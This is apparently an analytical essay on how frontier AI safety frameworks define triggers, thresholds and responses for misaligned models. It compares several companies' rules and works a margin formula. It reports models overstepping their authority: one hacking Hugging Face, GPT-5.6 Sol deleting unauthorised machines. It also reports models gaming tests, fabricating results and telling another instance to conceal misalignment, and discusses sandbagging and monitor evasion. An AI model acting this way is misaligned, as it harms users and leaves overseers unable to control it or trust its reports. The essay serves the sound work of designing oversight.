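# Safeguards against a misaligned model: how AI companies' safety frameworks should specify triggers and responses

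## Safety frameworks and the risk of a misaligned model

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities or behaviours of its models require which protections. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, surveyed twelve such policies in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (first published in 2024).

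AI companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with people who might use a model to do harm. A smaller part covers misaligned models, which pursue aims or take actions their developers did not intend and would not approve. Developers have largely given their rules on misalignment the same structure as their rules on misuse, but that structure suits misalignment less well.

### The if-then rule

The core of a safety framework is a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until they are ready. In practice, the developer tests the model, compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand, and acts if the model has reached it.

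A trigger is a stated condition that obliges the developer to act. The threshold is the measured level at which the trigger counts as met. The response is what the developer must then do, which may be to add protections, gather more evidence, limit use, or halt. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or scale of harm from a model.

The Carnegie primer works through the case of a model that could coach a malicious amateur in making a weapon of mass destruction, giving the amateur a substantial chance of success. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do these things should not deploy or keep the model.

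Such a capability is hard to measure directly. The ideal experiment would give a group of novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, sets of questions. These tests are usually easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that the model is far from dangerous, but a good score shows only that it might be close. Some developers therefore act when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. The safety margin is the gap between the capability level that triggers a response and the level believed to be dangerous.

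A conditional rule is appealing partly because people can support it without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities within a year should expect the protections to take effect soon, while someone who thinks the worry is fanciful should expect companies to do little more than test. The rule also gives a company's staff a target to plan for. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next level of protections in time.

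### Frameworks since 2023

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the framework's best-known provision as a commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped write the policy, and a week later it explained the general approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR presented such policies as a first step that companies could take themselves and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk.

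OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It graded four kinds of danger from low to critical: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with mitigations in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early comparison of the two companies' documents by the Federation of American Scientists, judged them a net gain and encouraged other developers to adopt their own frameworks, but found both documents underspecified and not cautious enough.

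In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed six signatories without a framework in late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. By then California had also passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

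OpenAI cut its scale to two levels in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as meaning that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as meaning that it could open unprecedented ones. High requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical also requires them during development. The revision also changed how OpenAI treats several capabilities that matter for misalignment. In 2023, model autonomy was one of the four graded dangers. The 2025 framework still tracks AI self-improvement and applies the two levels to it, but it puts long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions amounting to severe harm without human direction), self-replication and the undermining of safeguards on a list of subjects for research. OpenAI said these areas did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, one of which is that the risk be measurable.

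On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was already revising its safety framework, as Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and its new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor what a model does. Earlier frameworks had mostly treated the model's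 own conduct as a secondary concern.

### Misuse and misalignment

In a case of misuse, a person who wants to do harm uses the model as a tool. The standard example is an amateur trying to build a weapon. The developer has to keep that person from getting the necessary knowledge from the model, and can train the model itself to refuse.

A model can be misaligned without anyone intending harm. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a test from October 2025 in which OpenAI checked how well a model could cite publicly available data. The model could not find the information it needed, so it put a file of its own on the internet and later tried to cite it as a source. The damage was slight, but the episode matters because the model took an action in the outside world that nobody had requested, in order to pass a test. Safeguards that depend on the model's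 cooperation, such as refusal training, are less useful when that cooperation is in doubt.

Misuse and misalignment are not always easy to separate. A model that could copy itself between servers and earn the money to pay for them would be dangerous whether a criminal launched it or it acted unprompted. METR had both possibilities in mind when it used this example in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Anthropic's first framework defined the risk of autonomy as something the model itself might do, whereas OpenAI's definition included people using an autonomous model for large-scale misuse. One trigger can therefore cover both dangers, although the safeguards tied to it may suit only one of them.

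Coverage has been lopsided all the same. The threats that most often appear in the twelve frameworks in METR's survey are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind alone names misalignment as a category. Naver and xAI list loss of control, Magic lists autonomous replication and Microsoft advanced autonomy, which leaves seven companies with no heading that plainly refers to a model acting on its own account. (Automated AI research, which several of the seven do include, is a partial exception, since a model that does research unsupervised has many chances to do it badly on purpose.)

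### Why misalignment is harder to write rules for

Test results are less trustworthy when the model might be misaligned. A developer testing for weapons knowledge mainly worries that the model would reveal more with better prompts, further training or extra tools, and can address this by giving skilled testers enough time. But a misaligned model can also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result, and even skilled testers may not be able to correct for that. OpenAI's research list includes sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. METR found that some frameworks evaluate for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's objectives when observed but secretly pursues conflicting ones. A test that finds no problem could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it is hiding its behaviour, and more tests of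 the same sort may not show which.

Misalignment also has no agreed measure. For weapons advice, the ideal experiment is at least easy to describe, and practical tests can try to approximate it. The equivalent for a model's tendency to act against instructions is much less clear. One success can show that a model is capable of something, but measuring a tendency means estimating a rate across an enormous range of tasks, most of which look unlike the test, and the conduct that matters most may be rare. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI reflects some of this difficulty. Its signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, but including propensities (what a model is inclined to do) is optional.

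AI companies have not agreed on which cases of misalignment to report. When OpenAI introduced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, it acknowledged that the industry had no explicit standards for this. Its November proposal suggests perplexity as a shared measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, so it could help show how capable a model has become, but it probably would not show what the model is inclined to do with that capability.

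### Internal deployment

Many rules take effect when a model is released. This makes sense for misuse by the public, which requires public access to the model. But a misaligned model can do harm earlier, during internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use it, even if the company never releases it.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* appeared in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed two incidents with unreleased models. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, a model published test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. OpenAI withdrew that model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use, but did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a plane on a test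 flight crashing into people who were never passengers.

Some researchers worry more about less visible harms. Models now help to build and monitor their successors, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate of how far this has gone. Anthropic chose the word "leads" and did the measuring itself, so the figure is best read as a rough indication. A model in that position could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. Such sabotage would be difficult to spot because nobody knows the right answer to a research question beforehand.

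Developers also have less and less time to notice that a model is misaligned. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports on a METR review that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the work but thought it was hard to say by how much.

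Legal duties here are light. When Transformer surveyed state laws, SB 53 was the only one in force on the subject. It requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but it sets no minimum standard for those practices.

### The parts of a complete rule

METR's 2023 scheme divided a policy into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. For a rule about a misaligned model it helps to cut the material slightly differently, into five parts:

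- the thing the developer measures
- the threshold
- who decides that the model has met it, and on what evidence
- the response
- what happens if the developer cannot deliver the response

A trigger is usually based on a model's capabilities, because these are easier to test, but it could also be based on observed behaviour or how much authority the model has inside the company. The choice of measure determines what the rule can detect.

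A developer setting a threshold must also choose a safety margin, which matters more if the model may be misaligned. One of OpenAI's 2023 conditions for rating a model Critical was that it could copy itself out of the company under the security then in force. The Federation of American Scientists objected that such a model can by definition escape, which makes the other mitigations worthless, and that a sounder rule would forbid training or possessing a model that came close to this level. The objection seems right, but the proposed rule would work only if a developer could tell when a model was close.

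Someone then has to judge the evidence. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A complete rule would also set the level of assurance, which is how confident the developer must be in a safety claim before relying on it. Some developers and researchers would present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

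The response should be specific enough that an outsider could check whether the company carried it out. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Google DeepMind's first framework let the company choose mitigations case by case. The response also has to suit the danger. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it from misbehaving unasked, but closer monitoring or narrower access inside the company might help.

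If a developer cannot carry out the required response, the usual fallback is to stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Several allow exceptions. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that circumstances have changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and keep its own safeguards more protective. METR had recommended some flexibility of this kind, provided that a developer using it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. The competitive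 pressure behind these exceptions is real. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and by November, Anews reported, it was citing the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

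## What a trigger can be tied to

A developer can tie a trigger to a model's capabilities, to its capabilities combined with its access, to how it has behaved, or to the failure of a safeguard. Published frameworks contain examples of all four, though most rely mainly on capabilities. Each type fails under different conditions, some of which a misaligned model can cause.

### Capability

A capability trigger applies once a model is able to do something, whether or not it is inclined to do it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must add protections at that level even if the model is entirely obedient, because a model with those skills could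 do severe harm if it turned out to be misaligned.

A major advantage of capability triggers is that they don't require anyone to catch the model misbehaving. A misaligned model might behave perfectly whenever someone is watching, but a test of its hacking skill may still show that it needs close supervision. Capability triggers also tend to come early, because a model will usually have a skill for some time before it does damage with it, and developers can often tell from the results of earlier models that a threshold is approaching. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a system looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

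This advantage shrinks if the model underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but a sandbagging model's true capabilities could be much higher. OpenAI suggests either finding a way to test the model that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper bound. Both options depend on someone suspecting sandbagging.

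A capability trigger also misses harm that takes no special skill. A model can delete the wrong files or report an experiment it never ran without being an expert hacker, and a rule about cyberattacks covers neither. Well-behaved models meet the trigger too, so the developer spends resources on safeguards that some models may not need. This is probably acceptable while developers cannot reliably tell an aligned model from a misaligned one.

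More seriously, the trigger doesn't distinguish between models that all meet it. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.6 versions it released in August 2026, Sol and Luna, as High in cybersecurity. A successor that was equally good at hacking but twice as likely to ignore its instructions would meet the same trigger and require the same safeguards.

### Capability combined with access

The same model is far more dangerous with the passwords to a company's code than in a sealed test environment. An access trigger therefore depends on both capability and use. The developer must act when a model with a certain capability is about to receive a certain tool, permission or role. OpenAI's 2025 framework has one such trigger, for models with High cyber capability in large-scale internal deployment.

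OpenAI added a broader trigger after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results). For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

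Because the developer decides what access a model gets, it can in principle know in advance when an access trigger will apply and withhold the access until the safeguards are ready. The trigger does not depend on testing the model's motives. It takes effect later than a trigger based on capability alone, but still before the model has the means to do harm, and it does not require safeguards on models that run only in isolation. It can also apply to internal deployment, which rules about release do not cover.

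Its weakness is that someone has to list the uses that matter. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning runs with its most advanced models, because it considered these the riskiest. It did not monitor all the other runs in which a model used tools. A model may also obtain access that nobody granted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) alone to contain a highly capable model. A trigger based on permissions would not have been enough in that incident, since the model went beyond its permissions.

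Access can also build up gradually. One team lets a model edit code, another lets it run the code, and a third gives it the credentials for a shared server. None of these decisions looks like a large-scale deployment. A well-written access trigger would name particular permissions, so staff have to check the rule each time they grant one. OpenAI's rules on which systems to test partly address this problem. A significant change in how it deploys an existing model can require a new assessment, and so can a significant agent that only its own staff will use.

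### Observed behaviour

A behaviour trigger applies when a model has misbehaved, for example by deceiving a tester, sabotaging a task or getting round a restriction. Such conduct is the most direct evidence of misalignment. A broadly worded trigger can cover misconduct nobody anticipated, and it can apply to models too weak to meet any capability threshold.

The monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 include a fairly strict example. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the pause applies only to the activity that raised the alarm, and the rule does not by itself require OpenAI to reconsider the model.

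A behaviour trigger takes effect only after the developer catches the model misbehaving, and by then the harm may be done. It can still give early warning of a serious incident if the model makes small, visible mistakes first.

An absence of incidents is harder to interpret. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR had reason to worry about this, since it had observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Developers train each new model partly to remove the faults they found in the last one, and this training may teach the model either to behave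 well or to hide its misconduct better. Recorded incidents fall in both cases. METR added that evaluators cannot distinguish the two through a traditional pre-release evaluation and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Behaviour triggers also give companies an incentive to monitor less, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, and so meet its trigger more often, than one that hardly looks. OpenAI monitored its internal deployments extensively and told METR what it had found. A less careful developer with the same model could have reported fewer incidents. A behaviour trigger therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring.

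The developer must also decide how much misconduct should set off the trigger. A single attempt to disable a monitor might be enough, whereas for lesser faults the rate matters more. Even a low rate can mean many incidents, since a model that oversteps its instructions once in 100,000 tasks will do so ten times a day if it carries out a million tasks a day.

### Loss of a safeguard

A developer's confidence in a model often depends on one or two safeguards, so a trigger can be tied to the loss of one. For example, many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive. If a new model no longer put such intentions into words, the developer would lose that protection, even if the model were no more capable than its predecessor and had done nothing wrong. A safeguard-loss trigger would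 require the developer to act at that point.

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It now evaluates this during training and again before deployment. A trigger based on such a test can take effect before the model misbehaves, because the developer tests the safeguard directly. The 2025 framework suggests, for instance, that testers act as a misbehaving agent and check that the monitors catch it. If the monitors caught noticeably less with each generation of models, the developer would have grounds to act.

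Developers would still miss some losses. A model's reasoning can become less readable gradually, with no obvious point at which it stops being informative. A model that recognises a test may reason openly during it and less openly elsewhere. The trigger is also useless for dangers the safeguard never covered, and for safeguards the developer did not realise it was relying on.

That last problem suggests a way to draft the whole rule. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Those limitations were in effect the safeguard, and a capability trigger detects when they no longer hold. A developer could do the same for every argument it makes for a model's safety, by writing down in advance what would show that the argument has failed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026,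 partly does this. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its justification, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail.

### OpenAI's wording since 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained one sentence on alignment, at the end of its rules on restricting development. OpenAI wrote that to protect against critical risk, it would need "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to start tasks at that level of risk unless explicitly instructed to. The trigger is a capability level, because the requirement applies to any model that reaches critical in any category before mitigations. OpenAI did not explain what evidence would be dependable, and it set no equivalent condition for models rated high.

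The same document spread other tests relevant to misalignment across its categories. It put tests for deception under persuasion, a category OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025. The model autonomy category in its illustrative scorecard included tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success without doing the task) and for breaking through the defences around a model's weights.

The 2025 framework gives misalignment much more space but attaches the safeguards to a narrow trigger. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires:

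- security controls
- safeguards against misuse for external deployment
- safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment

It makes sense to tie the trigger to cybersecurity, the skill that would most help a misaligned model escape supervision. A model that was skilled at hacking and could also act alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks.

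OpenAI's framework has weaker safeguards for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in this category when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The only response OpenAI lists at this level is security controls, which limit access to the model and to the company's systems. These controls help prevent theft and might restrict some of what the model can reach, but they would do little to stop a model with legitimate access to a research project from deliberately doing the work badly.

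This is a strange omission, because a model that is High in self-improvement would have more opportunity than most to sabotage research. If a model reached High in self-improvement before it reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI could use it throughout its research, and the framework's main table would not require any misalignment safeguards. So far, models have reached High in cybersecurity first. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and found that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement.

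An appendix to OpenAI's framework describes safeguards against a misaligned model and sets out five claims of safety they could support at the High level in any tracked category. But OpenAI calls these examples illustrative, and it assigns requirements to thresholds in the table. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) welcomed the new attention to internal deployment and noted that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment.

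The long-range autonomy category could have filled this gap. OpenAI puts it on the research list, with a "potential response" of requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category. That would cover self-improvement and biology as well as cybersecurity. But the word "potential" makes the requirement sound provisional, and OpenAI adds that it will decide how long-range autonomy should affect deployment as the category matures. People later disputed how this entry relates to the cybersecurity rule.

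The same list includes a behaviour trigger, which applies when OpenAI discovers that a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category can undermine its safeguards, or is inclined to. The potential response is to ensure that the case for those safeguards still holds given that discovery. OpenAI's examples of such behaviour include deception, collusion with the models that oversee it, and gradual sabotage of safeguard code. Of the framework's descriptions of what to look for, this one comes closest to describing misalignment itself.

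OpenAI's framework also has a short trigger for the loss of safeguards. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This trigger covers the right event, but it leads only to a review and does not itself restrict the model in the meantime. At the Critical level, by contrast, OpenAI's table requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

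OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and under the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI described it as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to those duties. It covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal deployment where a model might circumvent oversight. Loss of control has its own category and three tiers, which combine a model's competence at long tasks with its ability to deceive:

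- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and deceives only in narrow situations where testers heavily prompt it to.
- **Tier 2:** the model is broadly equivalent to an expert on sustained work, and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought.
- **Tier 3:** the model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

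These descriptions capture the danger much more directly than a test of hacking skill does. A model reaches Tier 3 only when monitoring has stopped being reliable, so the tier itself includes the loss of a safeguard. But OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and it attaches no particular response to any of them. Its general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it does not define that level for each tier. An outsider who knew that a model had reached Tier 2 therefore could not work out what OpenAI had to do.

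The tiers also require two abilities at once, so a model that was good at evading monitors but mediocre at long projects would fit none of them neatly. Such a model might be less dangerous than an expert one, but a developer would surely want to know that its monitoring had failed.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI was still using the two-level scale on 5 November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the higher level, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

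OpenAI's practice now goes further than its written framework. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is in effect an access trigger, and it covers more than the 2025 rule because it does not depend on a High rating in cybersecurity. But a company can change a practice described in a blog post more easily than a commitment in its framework.

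### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic has tied safeguards against misalignment to AI research ability for longer than OpenAI has. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company would require stronger security and a written safety case. In the written case, Anthropic would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The trigger is close to OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, but the response addresses the model's goals as well as the security of its weights.

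The February 2026 rewrite of the policy added a sabotage threshold for models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and covertly. Together, these must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. This access trigger is better than OpenAI's because it does not depend on hacking skill, so a model that merely writes most of a company's code could meet it. The main response is to analyse the risk in a published report. A separate threshold covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

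The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning. Both concern stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use the details of its own deployment). A model reaches Level 1 when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that, without further precautions, the model could significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning.

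Level 1 is a capability trigger, and the natural response is to begin that monitoring. Level 2 is a safeguard-loss trigger, since the model reaches it when the monitoring begun at Level 1 is no longer enough. The two levels fit together well, and the wording requires only that the company be unable to rule out the danger. But Google DeepMind leaves the response at Level 2 largely to future research and describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. It has firmer rules for advanced AI research capabilities, requiring a safety case for both large-scale internal deployment and external release.

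xAI uses observed behaviour. Its August 2025 Risk Management Framework relies on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when it is under pressure to lie. To deploy a model, xAI requires it to be dishonest in less than half of the cases. Outsiders can run the benchmark and compare the answer with the rule, which is more than most of these triggers allow. But lying under pressure is only one symptom of misalignment. A model could pass while sabotaging code, and a model that recognised the benchmark could be honest for as long as the test lasted. The rule also governs deployment, so a model that failed could still be in use inside the company.

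Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but has no trigger for a misaligned model. It requires Meta to act on such a model only if the model is capable enough in those fields. The framework's successor, which Meta introduced with its Muse Spark model in April 2026, added loss of control to the risks the company assesses.

### Whether GPT-5.6 Sol met a trigger

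GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful test of these rules because OpenAI found that it behaved worse than its predecessor in one respect. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding tasks, where a model writes and runs code with some independence. This included taking or attempting actions the user had not asked for. OpenAI added that the absolute rates remained low.

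In one of the card's examples, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote machines. When Sol could not find them, it turned to three others without asking, stopped processes running there and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some work might have been lost. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that another of OpenAI's examples was Sol making up research results. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, and advised users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* reports that Micah Carroll of OpenAI called the coding results concerning.

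The rise does not seem to have met any binding trigger. Sol's cyber capability already required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, however well the model behaved. OpenAI judged Sol to be below Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement, and neither judgement depended on how often the model exceeded its instructions.

The nearest match is OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards. One instance of a model telling another to conceal evidence of misalignment looks very much like the deception and collusion the category describes. Sol was also High in a tracked category, as the entry requires. The case for its safeguards should therefore have been robust to this tendency, but the framework lists such robustness only as a potential response.

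Sol's conduct is also hard to place in the loss-of-control tiers. Tier 1 describes deception that testers have to prompt heavily, but some of Sol's misconduct occurred without such prompting. Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection reliably, and no number of recorded incidents can establish that, because all of them were detected. A developer would need to test its monitors separately to find out whether a model had reached Tier 2.

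Anthropic's sabotage threshold would not have been met by the change either, because it depends on a model's access and abilities, not on how often it misbehaves. xAI's honesty score might have changed, but only if the same tendency made the model lie more under pressure. All these frameworks lack a trigger for deterioration. Such a trigger would require the developer to explain any marked rise in unauthorised actions from one model to the next and to reconsider the new model's access. A low absolute rate would not exempt the developer from this, particularly if it was about to use the new model more widely than the last one.

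OpenAI eventually used Sol as the reference point for its August monitoring rule, but a better-behaved model with the same capabilities would also have to meet it.

The following table sets out the main triggers that bear on a misaligned model, with the date of each version.

| Company and version | Trigger | Measure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | Critical risk in any category before mitigations | Capability tests | Dependable evidence that the model will not start critical-risk tasks uninstructed |
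| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High cyber capability in large-scale internal deployment | Capability tests and scale of internal use | Misalignment safeguards and security controls |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High self-improvement capability | Effect on researchers' work, against a 2024 baseline | Security controls |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework (research category) | Long-range autonomy, with High or Critical capability in a tracked category | Still under development | Potentially, a misalignment safeguards report |
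| OpenAI, 2025 framework (research category) | Ability or inclination to undermine safeguards, with High or Critical capability in a tracked category | What testing or monitoring discovers | Potentially, a safeguards case robust to the discovery |
| OpenAI, May 2026 governance framework | Three loss-of-control tiers, mostly exploratory | Autonomy, deception and evasion of monitoring | None specific to a tier |
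| OpenAI, August 2026 monitoring rule | Tool use in evaluations or reinforcement learning by a model at Sol's level or above | Comparison with Sol's capability | Monitoring, and a pause if staff cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 policy | Ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work | Capability assessment | Stronger security and a written case on misalignment |
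| Anthropic, February 2026 policy | Opportunity for high-stakes sabotage | Reliance, access, autonomy and covert ability | Published risk report |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Instrumental reasoning, Level 1 | Situational awareness and stealth | Automated monitoring of reasoning, as an example |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Instrumental reasoning, Level 2 | Whether monitoring of reasoning is still enough | Largely left to research |
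| xAI, August 2025 framework | Dishonesty in half or more of cases | MASK benchmark | No deployment |
| Meta, February 2025 framework | None specific to misalignment | None | None |

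## Where to set the threshold

Once a developer has chosen what to measure, it has to decide what result will meet the trigger. The threshold has to be below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because by the time a test confirmed that a model had reached that level, the developer could have been running it for months without adequate safeguards. The size of the safety margin should depend on how much warning the developer needs.

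### Why developers need a margin

Tests usually understate what a model can do. The score depends partly on the prompts, the time allowed, and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). OpenAI tries to correct for this by testing at the highest-capability settings, with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

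Models also improve between tests. The success rate of OpenAI's models in capture-the-flag exercises (hacking puzzles with a known solution) rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. A company that tested every three months could have gotten a weak result and then a strong one, with no test in between.

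Safeguards take time to build. OpenAI spent several weeks in August 2026 strengthening and testing its protections for Astra, even though it had been improving its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. A developer that needed a new kind of safeguard would probably take longer.

### A formula for the margin

A developer can combine these delays and errors into a rough calculation:

> trigger level = dangerous level / (under-measurement factor × 2^((months between tests + months to build safeguards) / doubling time in months))

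The under-measurement factor is the model's actual capability divided by the capability measured by the test. The doubling time is how long the measured capability takes to double.

The formula requires capability to be measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful. METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known candidate. METR times people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, though the model may need much less time. The time horizon is a reasonable proxy for long-range autonomy, since a model that cannot sustain a long piece of work is unlikely to carry out a long attack.

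Suppose that models become dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, that tests understate the horizon by a factor of 1.5, that the developer tests every three months, and that it needs three months to build safeguards. If the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger should be at about 9.4 hours.

To see why, suppose a model's real horizon is about 14 hours, but it scores just under 9.4 and so doesn't meet the trigger. Three months later, the developer's newest model has a real horizon of about 24 hours and scores about 16, which meets the trigger. The developer then spends three months building safeguards and finishes them just in time, when its newest model has a real horizon of 40 hours.

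All of these inputs are illustrative. METR's scale has no agreed danger level, and the factor for under-measurement is largely a guess. The doubling time is better studied, but published estimates range from 89 days to about seven months, depending on the period. The following table shows how much this matters, and what the developer would gain by building the safeguards in advance.

| Doubling time | Trigger if safeguards take three months | Trigger if safeguards are ready |
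|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6.4 hours | 13.1 hours |
| Four months | 9.4 hours | 15.9 hours |
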